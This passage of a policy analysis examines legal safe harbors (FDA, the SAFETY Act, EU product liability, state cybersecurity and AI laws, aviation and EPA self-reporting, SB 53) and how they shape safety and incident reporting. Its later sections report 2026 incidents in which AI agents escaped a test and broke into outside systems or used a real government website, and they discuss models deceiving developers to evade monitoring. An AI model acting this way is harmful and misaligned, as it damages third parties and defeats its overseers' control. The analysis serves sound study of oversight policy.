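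If that explanation is right, liability partly replaced the FDA's review. But relaxing review also changes other things, including how quickly a company can release an improvement. The FDA also picked these devices partly because they seemed safe, so the results may not hold for a new technology whose dangers nobody understands yet.

### Anti-terrorism products and the SAFETY Act

Another federal safe harbor covers a new technology with poorly understood dangers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security companies worried that a single failure to stop an attack could bankrupt them, so Congress passed the SAFETY Act of 2002 (Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies). Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviews individual products and offers two main levels of protection.

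The first, called designation, caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry. DHS cannot require more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy without distorting the product's price. Designation also rules out punitive damages and moves claims to federal court. If DHS requires $50 million of insurance and the seller would otherwise be liable for $2 billion after an attack, the cap removes 97.5% of its liability.

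When deciding whether to grant designation, DHS considers whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without protection. The last criterion matches Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for regulatory approval.

Certification, the higher level, requires DHS to find that the product performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. The seller can then rely on the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. A plaintiff can defeat this defense only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in giving DHS information about the product. Products still in testing can receive a temporary form of designation.

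Since 2004, DHS has approved many hundreds of products and services, including explosives detectors, baggage screening, security guards and building security plans. The National Football League obtained certification for its stadium security guidelines in 2008, and in 2015 the cybersecurity company FireEye obtained it for software that detects attacks on computer networks. Because "technology" covers services and written procedures as well as equipment, rivals that use very different methods can all qualify, but each has to apply separately and show that its own technology meets the requirements.

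Designation lasts five to eight years, after which the seller must apply for renewal. This lets DHS drop a product that no longer works against current threats. But units sold during the term remain protected after it ends, so the expiry gives the seller no legal reason to replace old equipment. Sellers have more freedom to improve their products than under *Riegel*, because they need to go back to DHS only about changes that could significantly reduce a product's safety or effectiveness.

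Buyers have a direct reason to choose an approved product, because an injured person can sue only the seller over its failure, not the customer who used it. Under federal purchasing rules, agencies are also supposed to consider SAFETY Act protection when they buy security technology. These incentives probably influenced some purchases, but no published study appears to compare sales of approved products with those of similar unapproved ones. The number of approvals doesn't show whether approval increased sales, since a company might seek protection for a product that was already selling well.

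There is even less evidence about the effect on harm. The protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism has occurred, and no court has yet tested them fully. The closest any case came to a full test was after a gunman fired on a music festival from MGM Resorts' Las Vegas hotel in 2017. MGM had hired a security company with SAFETY Act certification, and in 2018 it sued more than a thousand victims to establish that the Act barred their claims. The Secretary had not determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the Act barred their claims.

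### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union keeps manufacturers liable even when they comply with safety law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

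The directive has a narrow defense for legal compliance. A manufacturer must prove that the defect exists because the product complied with legal requirements. Suppose a law requires a machine to shut down when it detects a fault, and the shutdown injures someone. The manufacturer could use the defense, since it had no lawful way to avoid the defect. The defense fails if the law only set a minimum and the manufacturer could have built something safer. Honda could not have used this defense against Geier, because federal law allowed Honda to install an airbag. Following an EU harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with safety law, but it does not shield a manufacturer from a claim for damages.

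Breaking a safety rule has a much larger effect. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. These rules reward developers for complying with safety law and keeping good records, but a developer that does both can still be liable.

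A second defense frees the manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The earlier 1985 directive had a similar defense. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the test was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. As in Judge Hand's tugboat case, following the industry's usual practice was not enough to avoid liability.

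The scientific-knowledge defense works against lock-in because new research can end a developer's protection, unlike a hospital's protection under the American guidance on health data. Once researchers publish a way to discover a flaw, a developer that still controls its software through updates can no longer claim that the flaw was undiscoverable. It may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Releasing an improved version does not by itself make the old one defective, which removes one of the reasons for delay that Galasso and Luo describe. Member states may exclude the defense in some circumstances, so a developer's exposure to liability can vary by country.

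The directive rewards only safety work that prevents the harms it covers. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though other laws may apply. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice could therefore save the developer from paying damages under the directive, while a filter that stops it from helping with financial fraud generally would not.

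## Defenses for following a recognized framework, from cybersecurity to state AI laws

Under the EU's revised directive, a manufacturer that follows a recognized standard can still owe damages for a defective product. Ohio is more generous to companies in data breach cases. Since November 2018, its Data Protection Act has given them an affirmative defense if their security program follows one of several published frameworks. A framework is an organized set of security goals or measures that a government agency or private body maintains and revises.

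*Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces the act to a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide that exposed millions of records. Regulators investigated for five years, and the settlement talks kept returning to what "reasonable security" meant, since most laws required it without defining it. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, asked a group of experts which practices companies should follow and how the state could get them to do so. The group recommended giving companies an economic reason to improve instead of trying to scare them.

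The case for such a defense is that careful companies suffer breaches too. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) gives the example of FireEye, a security company whose software was certified under the SAFETY Act. Attackers broke into FireEye in 2020 through SolarWinds, one of its suppliers.

### What an Ohio company must prove

The company must have a written security program and follow it. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* requires the program to include administrative, technical and physical safeguards and to "reasonably conform" to a listed framework. How extensive the program must be depends on the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the data, and the cost of security tools.

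Any company can follow one of six frameworks or a combination of them. The six include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the Critical Security Controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Companies already subject to certain federal security rules, such as hospitals under HIPAA, can follow those rules instead. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with another listed framework.

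The Critical Security Controls are fairly specific measures, while NIST's framework consists mostly of outcomes and leaves companies more choice in how to achieve them. One outcome is that the organization protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its stored data. Encryption is an obvious way to protect confidentiality, but a company that uses another method can still conform. Ohio's defense therefore favors encryption less than the exemptions in breach notification laws do.

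The defense applies only to tort claims that poor security led to a breach. KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* notes that it does not cover contract claims, claims under other statutes or enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. The company has the burden of proof. Whether its program reasonably conforms to a listed framework is generally a question of fact, so a jury may decide it years after the company paid for the program. Most of the listed frameworks have no official certificate that could settle the question, according to Jodka's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure*.

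A company that can prove all this would often win a negligence case anyway. The defense helps only when a court would have found the company careless even though it followed a framework, as Judge Hand found the tugboat owner careless despite following industry custom. Suppose a company would lose 30 of 100 similar-sized breach lawsuits without the defense. If it can prove conformity in 20 of those 30, the act removes two-thirds of its tort liability. But the facts that make a company look careless, such as a server that nobody updated, may also show that it did not follow its own program. If it can prove conformity in only five of the 30, the act removes a sixth of its liability.

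A company has one year from the publication of a revised framework to conform to it. A company that combines several frameworks has a year from the latest revision. NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, so companies using the previous version had until February 2025 to switch.

This deadline prevents the kind of lock-in that affects HIPAA's list of identifiers. It also works faster than the Superfund rule, because new versions don't need government approval. But Ohio's legislature would have to amend the statute to add a new framework. The statute still refers to NIST's framework by a title that NIST dropped in version 2.0, although a court would almost certainly treat the two as the same framework.

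Ray (2022), in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security*, argues that the act in effect defines reasonable security as a process. Under the listed frameworks, an organization assesses its own risks and chooses measures to match. Ray sees this as a way to make guidance for companies more specific while keeping it flexible.

### How other states changed the terms

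Other states copied much of Ohio's wording but changed what companies gain and what they must do. The table draws on Curtiss and on Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025).

| Law | What a company gains | Companies covered | Main difference from Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2021 | Defense to claims over poor security, breach response or notification | Businesses generally | Accepts a company's own reasonable program |
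| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Businesses generally | Six months to adopt a revised framework |
| Iowa, 2023 | Defense to tort claims | Businesses generally | Minimum spending on security |
| Oklahoma, 2023 | Defense to tort claims | Hospitals | Must conform to two federal health laws |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions | Private entities | No security program required |
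| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Requirements increase with number of employees |

Connecticut offers companies little in return for its tighter deadline. Its statute protects them from punitive damages, but not if the security failure resulted from gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct. Courts usually award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, so the protection is unavailable in most of the cases where a company would need it. Curtiss doubts that it will persuade many companies to adopt a framework.

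Utah's law is more generous because it lets a company design its own program if the program meets certain requirements. A firm with a better method therefore does not have to fit it into a listed framework. However, a company with a qualifying program still loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of that threat.

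To qualify for Iowa's defense, a company must spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on its security program. Curtiss explains that this is the possible damage from a breach multiplied by its probability. If a breach could cause $50 million in damage and has a 10% chance of happening, the company must spend at least $5 million. If the program reduces that chance to 2%, the requirement falls to $1 million at the next calculation. The company can then cut its budget by 80% and keep the defense, though the risk may rise again. The company also makes the estimate itself, often with little data, and a low estimate saves it money. Quinn Emanuel expects the spending requirement to make the defense much less useful in practice.

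Tennessee's 2024 law protects companies from class actions over breaches unless they caused the breach through gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct. Because the law does not require a security program, it favors no framework or technique, but it weakens the incentive to invest in any of them. By contrast, a separate Tennessee privacy law, in effect since July 2025, gives companies a defense if their written privacy policy reasonably conforms to NIST's Privacy Framework.

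Under the Texas law, companies with fewer than 20 employees need only simple measures such as password policies and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full framework. Elsewhere, the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbor bills for data breaches in 2024.

Congress created a weaker incentive for health care organizations. *Evaluating Medical IoT (MIoT) Device Security using NISTIR-8228 Expectations* (2021) explains that an amendment signed in January 2021 directs HHS to consider, when investigating a breach, whether an organization used "recognized security practices" during the previous 12 months. These include practices based on NIST guidance. Because of the 12-month period, an organization cannot earn credit by adopting the practices only after an attack. Organizations that qualify may receive lower fines and shorter audits, but they get no defense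 against patients' lawsuits. HHS decides how much credit to give, so a hospital cannot calculate in advance how much it will benefit from complying.

### The missing evidence on security

In January 2026, more than seven years after Ohio's act took effect, Curtiss described these state laws as untested in court. No published ruling appears to decide whether a company's program reasonably conformed to a framework. Bob Hackett, a state senator who co-sponsored Ohio's act, has suggested that it may discourage people from suing. But companies also settle many breach lawsuits before a court rules on any defense, so the lack of rulings does not show that the act deters claims.

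There also appears to be no published study of whether these laws increased the use of frameworks or reduced breaches. Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* reported in 2022 that it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response to the laws.

Shackelford and colleagues provide a rough baseline from Indiana, which had no such defense. Their survey of organizations there received 197 complete responses, a response rate of about 6%. About 30% of respondents said their organization used an outside framework or similar tool for security decisions, and 59% of those used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Another 34% did not know. Use was more common in organizations with more than 50 employees (48%) than in smaller ones (17%).

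Organizations interested in security were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower. Even so, a good number of companies seem to follow frameworks without a legal reward. If Indiana created a defense like Ohio's, these companies would gain protection for work they already do, and the law would improve security only by persuading other companies to follow frameworks too.

Insurers may also persuade companies to improve their security. Almost half of the respondents' organizations had cyber insurance, and 48% of these said their insurer required particular security measures. A study of a safe harbor would have to separate its effect from that of insurers' requirements, perhaps by surveying companies in neighboring states before and after one state passes a safe harbor law.

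### Texas: a defense for finding your own violations

State legislators applied the same approach to AI before anyone had measured its effect on cybersecurity. They relied mainly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. Texas's law gives the framework a smaller role than some summaries suggest.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state can enforce the act, so injured people cannot sue under it. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the repair. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a fixable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000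 for one that cannot be fixed. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

The act protects a defendant that discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized risk management framework

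Lawyers have read the last item differently. DLA Piper (2025) treats compliance with a framework as a separate safe harbor. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition for companies that find a violation through their own review. The act's wording supports the second reading, because everything in the list is a way of discovering a violation. A company that finds its violation by red-teaming is protected without following any framework, but this provision does not protect a company that follows the framework perfectly and fails to discover its violation.

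A company that tests its product may create evidence that it knew about a danger, which gives it a reason not to look, as California's first breach notification law did. Texas's protection for testing addresses this problem because finding a violation can help the company. The defense belongs to the company and does not protect an outside researcher who tests a system without permission.

But the act does not say that, to qualify for this defense, the company must fix the violations it finds. A court might add that requirement, since it would be strange to protect a company that discovered a violation and continued it. The legislature could have avoided this uncertainty by writing the requirement into the act.

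The defense probably gives companies only a weak reason to do more red-teaming, because the act's other provisions leave little liability for it to remove. Most of the act's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. If a test reveals that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, the developer has found a serious problem but probably not a violation, unless it intended the chatbot to do this. The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it tested anything, and the 60-day period lets a company avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem after the attorney general complains.

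### Colorado: a framework defense that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given frameworks a larger role. It would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's detailed duties would have had a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care. Deployers' duties included a risk management program, and the act named NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging it.

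The act also had an affirmative defense similar to the one in Texas, but with stricter conditions.

| Condition of the defense | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the violation through feedback, testing or internal review | Yes (or by following state guidelines) | Yes |
| Fix the violation | Not stated | Yes |
| Follow a recognized framework | Only if internal review found the violation | Always |

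The Colorado version gave companies a reason to both do red-teaming and run a risk management program, since neither was enough by itself. More liability was also at stake, because a company could breach the duty of care without intending to discriminate.

None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its start date of February 1, 2026. They could not agree on changes in the regular 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special session that August, they only postponed the start date to June 30, 2026.

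On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements when companies use AI in important decisions about people, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, criticized the loss of safety and testing requirements.

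As of early December 2026, the new law is not yet in force either. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Once Colorado removed the duty of care, it had no reason to presume that a company had met it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) still expects businesses to use AI frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Following a framework would then serve as evidence, much as meeting safety standards does in most product lawsuits, but would not guarantee protection. Companies that adopted a framework in 2024 to prepare for the act lost the promised legal benefit before they could use it. Other companies may hesitate to spend money the next time a law promises such a benefit.

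### What NIST's AI framework asks for

NIST's framework lists 72 outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Broadly, an organization following it assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies them, measures them and acts on them. A separate profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, covers 12 risks, including false information and help with making weapons, and lists more than 200 suggested actions.

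Under one "measure" outcome, the organization chooses how to measure its risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Another calls for regular safety evaluations and for showing that the system is safe to deploy and that its remaining risk is within the organization's risk tolerance. Under "manage", the organization has a way to override or shut down a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people know who is responsible for doing so.

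Meeting these outcomes takes more than paperwork, since the last one requires an organization to be able to turn its system off. But the framework sets neither a tolerable level of risk nor a standard for how thorough an evaluation must be. Critics of process-based safe harbors can therefore object that a company with good documents may qualify despite weak safety work.

Suppose two companies build chatbots that answer medical questions. The first has its staff try 200 questions and accepts one dangerous answer in 50. The second hires doctors to write 20,000 questions and accepts one dangerous answer in 10,000. Each has evaluated its chatbot and kept the measured risk within its own tolerance. A court could decide that the first company's testing was too weak to count as substantial compliance, but neither the framework nor the Texas act specifies how much testing is enough. If both companies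 qualify, the second has paid much more for the same legal protection.

Defenders of the framework can reply that it lets companies choose their own techniques. If the second company finds that monitoring a model's internal activity catches dangerous answers better than its current filter, it can switch without asking a regulator or losing its protection.

The freedom to adopt a better technique is a good answer to the concern about lock-in, but not to the concern about effort. An organization still needs a reason to pay for the better technique, and a safe harbor weakens the reason that ordinary liability provides. A framework-based safe harbor is less likely than an encryption exemption to preserve an outdated technique, but it may still reward the cheapest program that a court will accept.

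Thaw's comparison of industries with and without mandatory security plans suggested that process requirements can do some good. But regulators could check those plans, while under Ohio's act nobody examines a program until someone sues.

Updates to the framework could also weaken or strengthen a defense without a vote in the state legislature. The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile and, unlike Ohio's law, gives companies no grace period after an update. NIST's priorities can change for political reasons. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from the framework.

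A state could make a framework-based defense harder to abuse by adding Utah's exception for known threats. For example, a developer would lose its defense if its records showed that its chatbot recommended dangerous drug doses and it left the problem alone until a patient was hurt, however well it had documented the risk. This would give developers a reason to write down fewer risks, so the exception would work best if it also covered dangers that a reasonable evaluation would have found.

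## Protection for reporting incidents and for testing systems

Some safe harbors protect people and companies that report their own problems, which counters the incentive to keep fewer records. American aviation has had such a safe harbor since the 1970s.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

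The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA can also fine them and suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA's staff may call a pilot with questions about a report. They then remove the names and send back the part of the form that identifies the pilot, stamped with the date, as proof that the pilot reported.

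An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it will waive the punishment for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must have had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The waiver covers only the fine or suspension, so the FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

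Filing a report takes a pilot little effort and can prevent a suspension that could mean weeks without flying. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected about two million reports. NASA warns that they cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Nobody can isolate the system's effect on crashes either, since cockpit warning equipment and pilot training improved over the same decades.

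Aviation is unusually well suited to incident reporting. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude generally finds out, and a controller may have seen it too, so pilots can't avoid learning of their errors by looking less carefully. A company that owns all the records of what its AI system did could avoid discovering incidents by not examining those records closely.

### Companies that report their own pollution

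EPA adopted its audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. EPA's civil penalties have one part based on the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the first part if the company meets all nine of the policy's conditions. It reduces that part by 75% if the company meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program. EPA can still collect the second part in both cases.

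Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off a repair, and the violation would normally carry a further $500,000 penalty for its seriousness. If an audit finds the violation, the factory pays $200,000. If a manager notices it by chance, the factory pays $325,000. The $125,000 difference is the reward for having an audit program, the technique this safe harbor recognizes.

The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, usually correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations found through monitoring the law already requires. An AI policy with the last exclusion would stop rewarding companies for disclosing what their monitoring found once the law required that monitoring.

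*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their enforcement effort away from these companies, which the improvement seems to justify. But the companies that chose to disclose may already have been planning to improve.

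*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies also expect regulators to investigate.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, however, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those EPA detected itself, and that many were failures to file or keep records. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations, or their audits may have been better at finding missing paperwork. Either way, regulators can receive many reports and still learn little about the most dangerous problems.

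### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

Before 2015, company lawyers in almost every sector advised against sharing information about cyberattacks because they feared lawsuits and antitrust claims. According to Lawfare, these fears discouraged sharing even where the legal risk may have been small. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details such as the address of an attacking computer. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against private companies for sharing indicators or monitoring their own systems in the ways the Act allows. According to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), sharing also does not waive legal privilege, and the Act limits the government's use of the information for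 regulatory enforcement. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

This immunity covers only the sharing. An AI developer whose agent broke into another company could share the agent's methods as indicators, but the victim could still sue the developer over the break-in.

The best evidence of use comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government system that passes indicators between participants in real time. The figures below are from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

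| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The legal protection did not change in these years, so it cannot explain the swings in sharing. Sharing collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because of one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Legal protection may have been necessary for these contributions, but it did not lead many organizations to make them.

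*CISA 2015 Reauthorization* lists several explanations for the low use of the Act. Companies still worry about liability, the Act protects only a narrow range of information, the government shares little in return, and much of the shared information has little value. The Act also protects companies that share indicators directly with each other instead of through the government system, and the inspector general's figures do not count this sharing.

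The protection has become unreliable. Since the Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, Congress has alternated between renewing it briefly and letting it lapse, and it is due to expire again on December 11, 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). No published study appears to have measured whether companies shared less during the lapses, which would be a good test of whether the protection matters.

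### California's duty to report AI incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act covers four kinds of incident:

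- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

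A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Reporting gives the developer little protection. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the act does not reduce the developer's liability for the incident.

SB 53 does contain another kind of safe harbor. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent reporting requirements, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with California's requirements. A draft bill in Congress has the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

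The high threshold has already excluded a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The statute's wording suggests this was because the agents stole data and damaged computer systems but caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

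A narrow definition spares developers from reporting trivial faults, but it fits poorly with the act's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes that purpose as producing evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. Near misses are often the least harmful source of such evidence. Other airlines could have learned from the United crew's narrow escape in 1974 if they had heard about it.

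### The federal directive of October 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the applications were incomplete and the department processed none of them.

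The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair any harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned they would not accept companies reporting late, doing too little to fix the problem or avoiding responsibility for it. The task force called this an obligation, but Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

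At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI model training. Neither step gave companies legal protection for reporting. Meanwhile, the administration was turning to legal liability to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A company that faces more liability has more to lose from a report that a plaintiff could use as evidence.

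When the task force met on November 12, it discussed legal protection mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, rather than for AI developers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says members discussed how to encourage these operators to report attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences". For AI developers, they discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. Protecting a bank that reports an attack does not remove the attacking system's developer's reasons to stay quiet. The meeting produced no rule or new legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

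A proposed amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) would do more for developers. It includes an affirmative defense for sharing information about AI security risks, provided the recipient uses the information for a security purpose and has reasonable controls against other uses.

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

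### Whether reporting rules encourage monitoring

A developer can report only the incidents it detects, so to meet a reporting duty well it needs logs of what its models do, monitors that flag unusual actions, and staff who can reconstruct what happened. These safety measures are already useful, and a rule that requires or protects reports makes them more valuable. GovAI notes that even the limited, voluntary investigations after some of the 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons for building safer systems. Other developers can use such lessons without having the same accident.

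But SB 53's reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer doesn't have to report incidents it never discovers. California's first breach notification law had the same weakness. In aviation, by contrast, the ten-day reporting period can start when a pilot should have known about the violation.

American law on child sexual abuse material shows how much reporting can depend on whether companies search. Online services must report such material when they know about it, and federal law limits their liability for doing so, but it does not require them to search. In 2023, Meta's services made more than 30 million reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while Apple made 267. The companies run very different services, and more of what Apple's users store or send is private, but a gap that large probably reflects a difference in how hard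 each company looked.

AI developers may look for problems but avoid calling them incidents. Many companies collect what the AI Incident Database calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without describing them as incidents or harms. Engineers can then fix the problems, but the problems don't get recorded in any system that counts incidents.

Late disclosures in 2026 are also a reason for concern. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two OpenAI breakouts as examples of the risk of underreporting, one involving the software library RubyGems in May and the other an Australian government health portal in June. Such delays could mean that a company was not monitoring for breakouts,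 or that it knew about them and did not disclose them.

An invented example shows what could change a developer's mind. Suppose its AI agents cause ten incidents a year, and each one that outsiders discover costs it $3 million in damages and lost business. Monitoring costs $1 million a year and lets the developer fix every incident before it does any damage, but the developer must then report all ten. Each report costs it $800,000 in investigation, legal advice and bad publicity. A safe harbor would halve that by keeping the reports out of court. The developer's total yearly costs would be:

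| Developer's choice | Outsiders would discover 2 of 10 | Outsiders would discover 4 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $6m | $12m |
| Monitoring, unprotected reports | $9m | $9m |
| Monitoring, protected reports | $5m | $5m |

If outsiders would discover only two incidents, the developer monitors only when a report costs less than $500,000, so its choice depends on the safe harbor. If they would discover four, it monitors even without protection. This matches what Toffel and Short found about pollution, where both immunity and recent enforcement made companies more likely to disclose.

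The developer could also monitor but illegally keep the results secret. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers make this riskier. The act also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, which makes it harder to avoid monitoring altogether. But each developer writes its own framework and can set a low standard.

Policymakers must also decide how much a safe harbor should forgive. The 2015 information-sharing law protects the shared information but does not change liability for the attack. The aviation and EPA programs waive part of the punishment, but the aviation program excludes accidents and the EPA program excludes violations that cause serious harm. Texas's defense for violations that a company discovers itself goes further and can excuse the violation. If reporting an AI incident erased all liability for it,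 a developer might find it cheaper to report incidents than to prevent them.

Even a well-designed reporting rule rewards detection more than prevention. A developer that trains its agents not to wander onto real websites has no incidents to report, so it gets no credit for avoiding them. Reporting rules also favor monitoring for distinct events, such as break-ins, over research into slower harms that would not show up in any log.

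### Legal risks for outside testers

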